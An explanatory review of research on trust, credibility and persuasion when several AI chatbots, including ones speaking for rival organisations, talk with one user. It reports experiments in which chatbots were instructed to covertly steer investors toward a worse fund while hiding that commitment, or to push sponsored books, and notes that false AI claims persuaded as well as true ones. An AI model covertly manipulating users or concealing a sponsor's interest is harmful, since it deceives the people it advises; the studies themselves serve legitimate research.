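# How people respond to several AI speakers in one chat: trust, credibility and persuasion when chatbots represent rival organisations

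## What a shared chat with several AI speakers is, and how trust and persuasion are measured

A shared chat is one conversation in which a single user and two or more AI speakers can all read and post messages. For example, a woman moving into a flat with electric heating might ask which of two electricity suppliers would cost her less over the winter. The first supplier's chatbot quotes a monthly price. The second supplier's chatbot, whose input includes the first answer, quotes a slightly higher price and adds that the rival's offer runs out in January. Rival bots are chatbots in a shared chat that speak for organisations competing for the same user's choice. The choice need not be a purchase. Yoon, Kim and Oh (2024), in *Designing and Evaluating Multi-Chatbot Interface for Human-AI Communication*, put the bots of two children's charities in one chatroom, and political parties could do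 the same with a voter.

In a shared chat, the user talks with two or more chatbots, and each bot can praise, correct or contradict the others in front of her. Many AI products run several agents on one request, with one searching, another checking the figures and another writing the reply, but the user sees a single answer under a single name. She has only one speaker to believe or doubt, and she doesn't see any disagreement among the agents. If she asks two suppliers' chatbots in separate chats, neither bot can read what the other wrote, so they can't rebut each other unless she passes on the claims. Public threads on the social network X, where people summon the chatbot Grok into an argument, come close to a shared chat, though they have many human readers.

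Most of what researchers know about trust and persuasion comes from simpler settings, in which one person reads one article or talks to one chatbot, and so do the basic terms.

### Credibility

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a listener judges a speaker to be. The idea owes most to Carl Hovland, a psychologist who led a research group on attitude change at Yale. The group divided credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker is likely to tell it. An electricity supplier's bot has expertise on the supplier's tariffs, but listeners have an obvious reason to doubt its trustworthiness because it represents the seller.

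Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much an article's effect on readers depends on its named source. They gave Yale history students four short articles on open questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine, and varied the source named on each article. Some students saw the submarine article under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it under that of Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the students had given their opinions and rated a long list of sources on a five-point scale from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy". Researchers still often measure credibility with ratings like these. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, and about 1% had rated Pravda as trustworthy.

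The main analysis covers the 61 students who came to every session. When an article carried a credible name, students moved towards its position in a net 23.0% of readings, compared with 6.6% when the name had low credibility. They learned the facts equally well either way, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz, so the name affected only what they accepted. The effect varied by topic. The gap was 36 points on submarines, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

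Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 points, and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4, a delayed rise that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers remembered the content but stopped connecting it with its author. They did not expect this to happen when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind, and they had picked sources that could plausibly have argued either side. A supplier's bot, by contrast, will always recommend the supplier. The experiment is good evidence that a speaker's name can matter a great deal, but it can't reliably show how much the name matters when everybody knows in advance which side the speaker will take.

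### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is a user's stated willingness to depend on a speaker, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For the electricity chat, an item might read "I would let this bot choose my tariff for me", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The woman could find a bot credible, judging it both expert and honest, and still not trust it with a year's contract.

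Reliance is the extent to which a person follows a bot's advice. A researcher could ask people which supplier is cheaper, show them a bot's answer, ask them again, and count how often their second answers follow the bot's. Someone with no better information may follow a bot she says she distrusts, and a questionnaire alone would not reveal this.

Persuasion is a change in attitude, intention or choice toward the speaker's position. To detect a change, a researcher needs a measurement from before the conversation or a comparison group that had a different conversation, and preferably both. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people answer three questions about a policy on 0–100 scales before and after a chat, and averaged the answers each time. In a separate experiment, they measured behaviour by recording how much of a £1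 bonus people gave to the charity Save the Children.

Many studies instead measure how convincing the speaker seemed. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, had users rate from 1 to 5 whether each bot's "messages were convincing". In their review of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues classify ratings of perceived effectiveness as proxies, distinct from direct outcomes such as a changed attitude.

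The proxy can mislead because people think well of arguments they already agree with. In the Yale experiment, when the article carried a credible name, 71.7% of the readers who already shared its position called the conclusion justified by the facts, against 50.0% of the other readers. Those who already agreed could not be persuaded much further. Ratings can also reflect how well a bot converses. *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, a 2023 paper on steering chatbots, includes a conversation after which the user agreed that a Save the Children bot was natural, coherent and consistent, but disagreed that it was persuasive or had raised their intention to donate, though this was only one user. With rival bots, the woman choosing a supplier may also give both a 4 out of 5 because both made a decent case, and then sign with the company she would have picked anyway.

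Being convinced can also lead people to rate a speaker more highly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people rated the AI fundraiser higher than human fundraisers on all 14 items about how it had tried to persuade them, and suspect that some of this was just a general sense of having been convinced.

### How persuasive one chatbot is

The same experiments provide a baseline for a single bot. People chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of a position on one of ten UK policies, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes about 13.9 points further on the 100-point scale than the control chat did. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen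 the issues, were paid to research them and could win cash bonuses. The gap was wider for donations, where the AI raised giving by about 21 pence of the £1 bonus over the control chat and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 means none) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.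 A high score for trustworthiness is therefore weak evidence that a bot told the truth.

Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The 13.9 points come from conversations with a single bot, with no other speaker to object. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, and the AI argued for a policy, not for an employer. A rival bot might reduce the effect by rebutting the first one or just by taking up half of the user's reading time, and a second bot on the same side might increase it. The single-bot conversations did not test any of these possibilities.

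### What more speakers might change

Designers of chats with several bots tend to assume that people will treat the bots somewhat as they would several people. This assumption is known as the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that computers deserve such treatment.

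In one early experiment, a computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own teaching. People who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the tutor. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the comparison with 132 people instead of the original 20 and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, but also that people today may assume the two computers are connected and be polite to both.

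Nass and colleagues reported in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) that people treated different computer voices as distinct agents, and judged praise of others more valid than self-praise and criticism of others less friendly than self-criticism. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of conversational agents in online health programmes, similarly reports that people prefer computers that praise other computers to ones that praise themselves, and dislike computers that criticise others. If this carries over to rival bots in a shared chat, people will like a bot less when it criticises its competitor, and will give more weight to the competitor's praise of a bot than to the bot's praise of itself. People in the early experiments also favoured a computer on their own team, and this may carry over too, since an organisation's name could work like a team label.

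It is less certain that this carries over to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original work typically involved single interactions with simple machines that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing about the user. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new enough, and give off enough social cues, for the hypothesis to hold. However, *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites a comparison of customer service chats in which users' opening messages were 14.5% less polite to AI assistants than to human staff. People seem to be polite to chatbots, but less so than to humans, so an experiment on several bots has to show a social effect rather than assume it.

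Several speakers can also influence a listener as a group. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that researchers were using "group" influence as a name for quite different things. Normative influence is going along with a group to fit in or avoid disapproval, while informational influence is going along because the group's agreement looks like evidence. Suppose five bots all tell a user that a heat pump would pay for itself. A user who gives in because disagreeing with all five feels awkward is under normative influence, and may well return to the old opinion after the chat. A user who reasons that five speakers are unlikely to be wrong is under informational influence, which normally leads to a real change of opinion, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*.

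Agreement among five bots is good evidence only to the extent that the bots are independent. Bots that run on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake. Agreement between rivals is better evidence, particularly when one of them loses a sale by agreeing.

How much a speaker's name or a head count matters also depends on how much the user cares about the question. This is a central claim of the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In the model, people take the central route when they weigh the arguments and the peripheral route when they go by cues such as who is speaking. The central route is more likely when a person's involvement is high, meaning that the issue matters to them. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates strong or weak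 arguments for a new exam requirement and varied the expertise of the source. The quality of the arguments counted for more than the source among students whom the change would affect, but the source counted for more among those who would have left before it came in. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. A sports celebrity's endorsement made more difference to readers with little involvement in the product, while good arguments made more difference to readers with a lot.

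The woman with the electric heating has reason to read the tariff details, while somebody idly comparing suppliers may go by the brand or by which bot wrote more. But the model also requires that a person be able to follow the arguments, and two bots posting at once leave less time for each, which could lead even an involved user to rely on names. In experiments, participants who have no real bill to pay or vote to cast are the most likely to go by the name above the message, so a study of rival bots that recruits them may overstate the effect of an organisation's name and understate that of its arguments.

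## The rival charities experiment: two chatbots asking one person for a donation

The pilot by Yoon and colleagues is the only experiment so far in which chatbots representing two rival organisations talked to the same user in one chatroom. One bot represented Save the Children and the other UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, and each had instructions to seek a donation for its own charity. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 participants chose UNICEF. Participants didn't donate real money, so they had little reason to consider anything beyond the charities' famous names.

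### How the chatroom worked

A language model wrote the bots' messages in the pilot, whereas hidden people wrote them in some earlier studies of several bots. Both bots ran on the same 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Yoon and colleagues built the website with oTree, an open-source platform for online experiments. Participants filled in surveys before and after entering a chatroom, which had a timer, an instruction box and a different colour for each bot.

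The two bots differed only in their prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The Save the Children prompt described the bot as "a highly reliable and excellent representative" of the charity and gave it the goal of persuading the user to donate. It listed the participants as the bot, a chatbot representing UNICEF, and a human who might give money. It told the bot to introduce itself, expect about ten turns and keep every reply to 50 words. The bot could talk about the charity's history, its mission and the ways to donate, using statistics, stories or emotional appeals. The UNICEF bot had the same prompt for its own charity.

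Each bot was also instructed to return a blank if a question had nothing to do with its charity. The Save the Children bot, for example, was not to answer someone who asked how to donate to UNICEF. The researchers call this rule "issue involvement", a term they take from Petty and Cacioppo's work, where it means how much an issue matters to the listener. The pilot's rule only determines which messages a bot answers, so the pilot doesn't test whether people who care more about a cause pay more attention to the arguments.

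When a message concerns both charities, both bots reply at the same moment, with Save the Children's reply always above UNICEF's. When it concerns one charity, only that charity's bot replies. When it concerns neither, as with a question about the charity Good Neighbors USA, neither bot replies.

This keeps the rivalry mild. If a user asks how UNICEF spends its money, only UNICEF's bot answers, and Save the Children's bot can't dispute the answer. In such a chatroom, the woman choosing an electricity supplier would have had to ask something that concerned both suppliers before the second bot could warn her about the first one's offer.

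Yoon and colleagues published one exchange in which the bots do compare themselves. The user asks, "How are you guys better than each other?" The Save the Children bot cites the charity's direct impact on children's health, education and protection and its speed in a crisis, then invites the user to compare its programmes with their interests. The UNICEF bot says Save the Children "does excellent work in education and health", then adds that UNICEF has a broader focus and serves 192 countries.

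Neither bot criticises the other. If Nass and colleagues' finding about praise carries over to chatbots, the compliment may have helped Save the Children. It may also have made UNICEF's bot look fair while it claimed that UNICEF had the wider reach. But the exchange is only a demonstration, and the researchers did not count how often the bots mentioned each other or measure what users thought of it.

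It is also unclear whether the UNICEF bot had read the message above its own. The researchers write that the bots recognise each other "without direct communication", because each prompt mentions the other bot. Its compliment names two of the areas that the Save the Children bot had just listed, but these could have come from the language model's training data. If the bots could not read each other's messages, the pilot was not quite a shared chat, and neither bot could have rebutted a specific claim by the other.

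### What the participants chose

The participants were 12 women and 8 men aged 18 to 31, half of them 20 or younger. Yoon and colleagues describe the pool as mostly tech-savvy students. Everyone chatted with both bots, so the study had no comparison group with one bot or none. After the chat, participants picked the charity they preferred, said how much they would be willing to donate, and rated each bot's messages from 1 to 5.

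| | Save the Children | UNICEF |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose the charity | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Amounts they said they would give | $5 to $1,000 | $0 to $5,000 |
| Messages convincing, persuasive and compelling (average) | 3.47 | 3.60 |
| Messages personally relevant (average) | 2.55 | 2.85 |

The researchers call the 70% a significant majority, but they reported only descriptive statistics and did not test whether it was significant. If each of the 20 participants had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would have turned up about 11.5% of the time (an exact two-sided p of 0.115). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a result significant. In a sample this small, one more vote for UNICEF would have brought the figure down to 4.1%.

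The 95% confidence interval for UNICEF's share runs from 46% to 88%, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight lead for Save the Children to a large lead for UNICEF. If the true share were 70%, a study would need roughly 50 participants to have a good chance of distinguishing it from an even split.

The two bots' ratings are even closer. They differ in convincingness by 0.13 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Because the same people rated both bots, a proper test would use the difference within each person, which can't be calculated from the published figures. For the gap in convincingness to be statistically significant, people's ratings of the two bots would have to correlate at about 0.97 or more, which is very unlikely. The gap in personal relevance would need a correlation of about 0.84 or more, which is less unlikely. Both bots averaged below the midpoint of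 3 for relevance, so participants on the whole leaned towards disagreeing that the messages seemed written for them.

If the preference for UNICEF is real, it's odd that the ratings are so close. Many participants may have just picked the charity they already liked. With 20 people, the mismatch could also be noise.

The dollar amounts are even less informative. The highest was $5,000, which is unlikely to be what anyone in a group of mostly students would have paid, and the ranges are given without an average. At least one person who chose UNICEF would have given it nothing, so not all of the 70% who chose it were willing to donate. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), an earlier paper that Oh wrote with Weiyan Shi and others, used real money. Its 790 participants talked with a single Save the Children bot, knowing that any donation would come out of their $2 pay.

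The pilot did not measure trust or credibility directly, so the data do not show whether people who found the UNICEF bot convincing did so because they believed it or because it wrote well about a cause they cared about.

### What two bots at once felt like

Participants' comments on the format were mixed. One found it effective to question several organisations at once, said the colour coding helped "a lot" in following the two bots, and liked the fixed order. Another could not pay attention to either bot because two messages arrived at a time and there was too much text to read. A third wanted a more natural flow, without the replies automatically appearing together. One person tried to catch a bot talking nonsense and ended up thinking it seemed like a real person.

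Length alone probably doesn't explain the complaint. Two 50-word replies total 100 words, about a third of what a single AI wrote per reply in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In their later fundraising experiment, people still rated the AI as more enjoyable to talk to than professional canvassers. Reading two sales pitches side by side and keeping track of who promised what may be more tiring than reading one long answer, but one participant's remark isn't enough to show that.

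The 50-word limit probably also made both bots less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of about that length and to human writing speeds, its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. Rival bots without a word limit could be more persuasive, or could tire the user sooner.

### Why UNICEF may have come out ahead

Even if the participants really did prefer UNICEF, they may have preferred it before they entered the chatroom. The first survey collected only demographic data, so there is no way to check. The lack of a baseline also undermines the comparison with an even split. If 70% of such students would have picked UNICEF anyway, 14 out of 20 is the expected result from two bots that had no effect. Yoon and colleagues suggest that future studies look at people's prior interest in children's charities.

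The order of the messages may also have mattered. UNICEF's bot came last in every joint reply, and in the published exchange it used that position to acknowledge its rival and then outdo it. Coming first can also be an advantage, particularly if the reader stops halfway. Because the order never changed, the effect of coming second can't be separated from the effect of being UNICEF. A larger study would have to vary name, order and wording separately.

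The researchers offer explanations based on what the bots wrote. The Save the Children bot kept ending its replies with appeals such as "will you consider supporting Save the Children?" and asked for relatively large sums, such as $50. The UNICEF bot pressed less and asked for about $15. When users asked about other ways to help, such as volunteering in person, the UNICEF bot named existing programmes like UNICEF UNITE, while the Save the Children bot named none.

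These differences arose even though the prompts were the same. They may be due to chance, since a language model words its replies differently from one conversation to the next. They may also come from the model's training data, if it contained more about UNICEF's volunteers than about Save the Children's. In that case, the same model and instructions would produce a better-informed bot for an organisation that people write about more. The pilot doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that identical prompts don't guarantee equally good advocates.

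*Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising*, an experiment with 609 people, offers some support for the idea that the smaller request helped. People were more willing to donate when a chatbot's appeal used an old fundraising technique, telling them that even a tiny gift is worthwhile. But saying that a small gift counts is not the same as asking for $15 instead of $50, and a bot that asks for more could lose some donors while getting larger gifts from the rest.

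### Testing the explanation from tone

A much larger experiment tested whether a bot's tone changes donations. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 previous charity donors in the EU and the UK to one of eight versions of a fundraising bot. The bot ran on GPT-4o, kept its replies under 50 words and chatted for three minutes. It collected for an invented charity, the Wildlife Protection Foundation, because people may have strong feelings about real ones. The charity's prior reputation therefore could not affect donations, as it could in the pilot.

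Each of the eight versions was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers made these traits extreme. The pessimistic, submissive and emotional bot apologised constantly, grieved over dead animals and never mentioned hope. The authoritative bots had instructions to make statements and ask no questions. Afterwards, participants imagined having €10 to spare and decided how much to give to the foundation.

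The donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). Authority and the use of emotional or rational appeals made practically no difference. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic bots, but this effect was borderline significant and accounted for about 1% of the variation. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a smaller experiment with 76 people, likewise found that personifying a charity's bot did not raise willingness to donate.

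Bots that researchers designed as opposites raised nearly the same amount, so a difference in tone between two bots with the same prompt is a poor explanation for a 14 to 6 split. It also looks doubtful that discomfort makes people give less. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the Save the Children bot's pushiness made users uncomfortable and reduced its donations. In the wildlife experiment, the pessimistic bots made people feel markedly worse, and people rated them less trustworthy and less competent, yet people gave no less. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may donate to relieve a bad mood, but stress that they did not test this and that psychologists dispute the theory.

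The wildlife experiment doesn't fully rule out the pilot's explanation. It varied the bot's manner, not the size of the sum it asked for or how many times it repeated the request. Some of the contrasts were also hard to notice. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether a bot was authoritative or submissive, and fewer than a quarter recognised the submissive bots when they were also optimistic. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Feeling bad about dead animals is also different from feeling annoyed with a fundraiser. Finally, each participant met only one bot, whereas someone in the pilot who was annoyed with one bot could give to the other charity instead, so a pushy bot may lose more when a gentler rival is on the same screen.

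Across all participants in the experiment, each extra point of trust in the bot, on a five-point scale, was associated with about €0.97 more for the charity. But participants trusted the pessimistic bots less, and those bots raised at least as much. The trust questions missing from the pilot would therefore have been useful, but they could not have replaced the choice of charity.

### Winning a share and raising the total

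The two charities compete for the user's donation, but neither receives anything unless the user decides to give. An argument that children in a war zone need help can therefore help both charities, whichever bot makes it. A bot can raise more for its own charity by making the user more willing to give or by drawing a donation away from the other charity.

The pilot can't separate these effects. Suppose 40 of 100 people would give without any chat, 28 to UNICEF and 12 to Save the Children. After talking to both bots, 60 give, 42 to UNICEF and 18 to Save the Children. Each charity has 50% more donors, and UNICEF's share is still 70%. Now suppose 40 of another 100 people would give without any chat, 20 to each charity. After the chat, 40 still give, but 28 choose UNICEF. The bots have added no donors overall, and UNICEF has taken eight from Save the Children. A study that measures only donors'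 choices after the chat would record 70% for UNICEF in both cases.

To tell the cases apart, researchers need a group that talks to neither bot, which shows what people would have given anyway, and groups that talk to each bot alone. Suppose UNICEF's bot raises the average gift to UNICEF by $3 on its own, but by only $1 when Save the Children's bot is present. The rival has then cost UNICEF $2 per person. If total giving is still higher with both bots than with either one alone, the second bot has brought in new money as well as diverting some. The pilot had none of these comparison groups, so it can't even show that two bots raise more than none.

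The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, also for Save the Children, had 2,888 participants, including a comparison group of 341 who chatted about something non-political. This group made it possible to tell that the professional canvassers had increased donations, and not only that the AI had beaten them. Because the money was real, the experiment could also show that the AI's lead came both from more people giving and from larger gifts. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But the experiment involved only one charity, and participants kept whatever they didn't give, so it can't show how much of the gain would have gone to UNICEF if a second chatbot had been asking on its behalf.

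Genç and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects, although they used only one bot. Their first task let people keep the imaginary €10, so it measured willingness to give. In a second task, participants had to divide €10 between the bot's charity and the one they had named as their favourite before the chat, so only the share could change. The bot's personality again made a borderline difference overall (p = 0.05), and no two versions differed significantly. If a second bot spoke for the favourite charity, the same task would measure what the pilot tried to measure, and the user's prior preference would be on record. The money was imaginary here too, but they cite research suggesting that using imaginary money distorts the amounts people give more than the differences between groups.

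The shared interest also limits how far the pilot's results apply to companies. The woman moving into her flat will buy electricity from somebody, so each supplier only has to win her from the other. Suppliers therefore have more reason than charities to have their bots attack each other, and UNICEF's compliment to Save the Children may be a poor guide to how those bots would behave.

No larger version of the pilot seems to have followed. Yoon and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and described its findings as preliminary. As of January 2026, the third author's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yoojung Oh*, listed no later paper by the three of them, although dblp could miss an article in a communication journal. Oh's 2025 papers are on other subjects, including trust in AI doctors and how people prompt ChatGPT.

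## What the organisation behind a bot does to its credibility

The charity pilot could not separate the effect of UNICEF's name from the effect of what its bot wrote. Other experiments have come closer by keeping the bot the same and changing what people know about the organisation behind it. They suggest that a company's political image can change how people respond to its bot's answers, while telling people about a financial interest has surprisingly little effect.

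An organisation can affect its bot's credibility through its reputation and through its stake in the user's decision. If the woman choosing an electricity supplier has heard that one of them bills its customers accurately, she may expect accurate figures from its chatbot too, even though the chatbot doesn't do the billing. But she also has reason to be suspicious, because the supplier makes money only if she signs. A message from a well-liked supplier's bot can therefore gain credibility from the supplier's reputation and lose some because of its interest in the sale.

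A bot often has another organisation behind it, the company that built its underlying model. Both charity bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a participant who distrusted OpenAI had the same reason to doubt each one.

The best-known account of this suspicion is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In their model, a person facing a persuasion attempt draws on what she knows about the topic, the speaker and persuasion itself. Her knowledge of persuasion includes what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to handle them. When she recognises a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. For example, she may treat "This offer ends on Friday" as useful information until she sees it as a way to stop her comparing prices.

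Friestad and Wright did not assume that people who recognise a tactic will resist it. A customer may recognise that a Friday deadline is a sales tactic and still sign because the tariff is cheap. But she can only discount a message because of the speaker's interest if she knows about that interest and thinks of it while reading. A chatbot that patiently answers her questions may not remind her of a salesman.

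### Grok and Perplexity in the same threads

On X, bots from two competing companies already answer in the same public threads. Anyone who doubts a post can tag Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or Perplexity, from the AI search company of the same name, and the bot will reply in the thread. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

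*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The researchers see this as a sign that attitudes to particular AI models are polarising. It could also partly reflect who uses X most or who has heard of Perplexity, and some people tag a bot as a joke. If Republicans choose Grok because they expect a friendlier verdict, they will often be disappointed, since both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

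When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In another 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, so people who read only one reply could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one they read. The remaining third were milder disagreements. Posts that attract both bots may be unusually contentious, in which case the two would contradict each other less often on ordinary claims.

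Neither name was a good guide to accuracy. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, a gap too small to mean much with so few posts. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time, which is not a high rate but is significantly higher than either bot's. The versions of Grok that developers can use outside X agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the human one. The name "Grok" covers systems of different quality, so a reputation earned by one will affect the others too.

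Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading an AI fact-check meaningfully changed how accurate people's beliefs were, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. The most likely reason is that Musk is one of the best-known figures in American politics, while few people associate Perplexity with a party.

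The experiment varied the name on a fact-check but not the number of bots shown. Grok and Perplexity also aren't quite rivals in these threads, because their makers compete for users but neither earns anything if a reader decides that a particular post is true. The result is therefore evidence about reputation and can't show how people treat a bot whose maker profits from what they believe. It is also unclear what readers do when the two bots contradict each other in the same thread. They might look more closely at the evidence or just believe the bot whose maker they prefer.

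### Warning people about a bot's politics

Most Americans do not yet have strong views about the politics of chatbots in general, so researchers can give a chatbot a political reputation and measure its effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk to ChatGPT for three rounds about one of their economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT's task was to change their minds truthfully.

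Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that chatbots can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. A third quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same message, along with a claim that OpenAI's Sam Altman might have ties to that party, and saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from it, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

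Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the one with the photograph. The warnings therefore cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the photograph warning. The photograph and the remarks about Altman seem to have added little, since the confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap almost entirely. The direction of the bias mattered, because both partisan warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness significantly more than the general remark about bias did.

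People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the others, which fits the idea that the warning gave them a reason to defend their side. Even after that warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its effect.

### A bank's chatbot and the wrong fund

A financial interest such as a commission is less vague than a political leaning, and it is easier to test with a choice that has a right answer, because bad advice is then easy to recognise. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed such a choice at the University of Bayreuth for *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors in their online experiment first decided how much play money, from 15 to 100 units, to pay into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9%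 of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

Because the index grew identically in both funds, the better one was whichever left more after fees. For a payment of *x* units, this means comparing

(*x* − 2) × 0.91 with (*x* − 6) × 0.97.

The two funds are equal when *x* is about 66.7. The first is better for a payment of 45 units (39.1 against 37.8), and the second is better for 100 units (91.2 against 89.2). One fund beats the other however the index performs, but it takes some arithmetic to see which.

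Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better fund. Three groups of 600 other investors could chat with an adviser before choosing. The first group's adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and as far as these investors knew, no organisation was behind it. The second group had the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank. A second participant played the bank and got £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the bot was promoting. The researchers drew that fund at random, so the bot promoted the better fund to some investors and the worse one to others. Its instructions were to steer investors subtly, keep to three short sentences and never mention that it was committed to a fund. The third group chatted with another participant, who earned a commission in the same way as the bank.

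The table shows how many investors in each group picked the better fund.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no organisation named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| The bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank's interest to make investors more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. When the bot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who resisted it was 0.8 percentage points higher for the bank's version (95% confidence interval about −7 to +9). A modest protective effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the roughly 29-point drop in good choices that the bot caused. Investors also rated the two chatbots' advice as equally influential, at 3.39 out of 5.

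Knowing the right answer did little to protect investors either. Those who had paid in 67 units or more picked the better fund 87.7% of the time without advice, perhaps because they simply looked for the lower percentage, but only 47.9% of the time when the bank's bot promoted the other fund.

The investors were told too little about the bank's conflict of interest for their behaviour to show that people who know about such conflicts don't care. Their instructions mentioned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund triggered it. The bot was instructed to tell anyone who asked that it had no information about the amount or structure. An investor who remembered the bonus still couldn't tell whether the recommended fund was the one that paid it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general remark about bias, which also didn't say which side the bot favoured,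 weakened the bot less than their partisan warnings did.

Greubel and colleagues did not measure whether investors had noticed or remembered the bank's interest. The comprehension questions covered only how often investors would decide and how much money they had. The "bank" was also an anonymous stranger, so it had no existing reputation.

The stakes were also tiny. At the index's expected growth, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence, and about 6 pence if they invested the full 100 units. Investors therefore had little reason to do the arithmetic or question the adviser's motives. The woman choosing an electricity tariff for a whole winter has much more to lose, and may be more suspicious of the supplier's bot than these investors were of the bank's.

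### Labelling sponsored recommendations

The investors did not know which option the bot was promoting, but in another experiment some shoppers could see this on the screen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

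Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct guesses, counting participants who had noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
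| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
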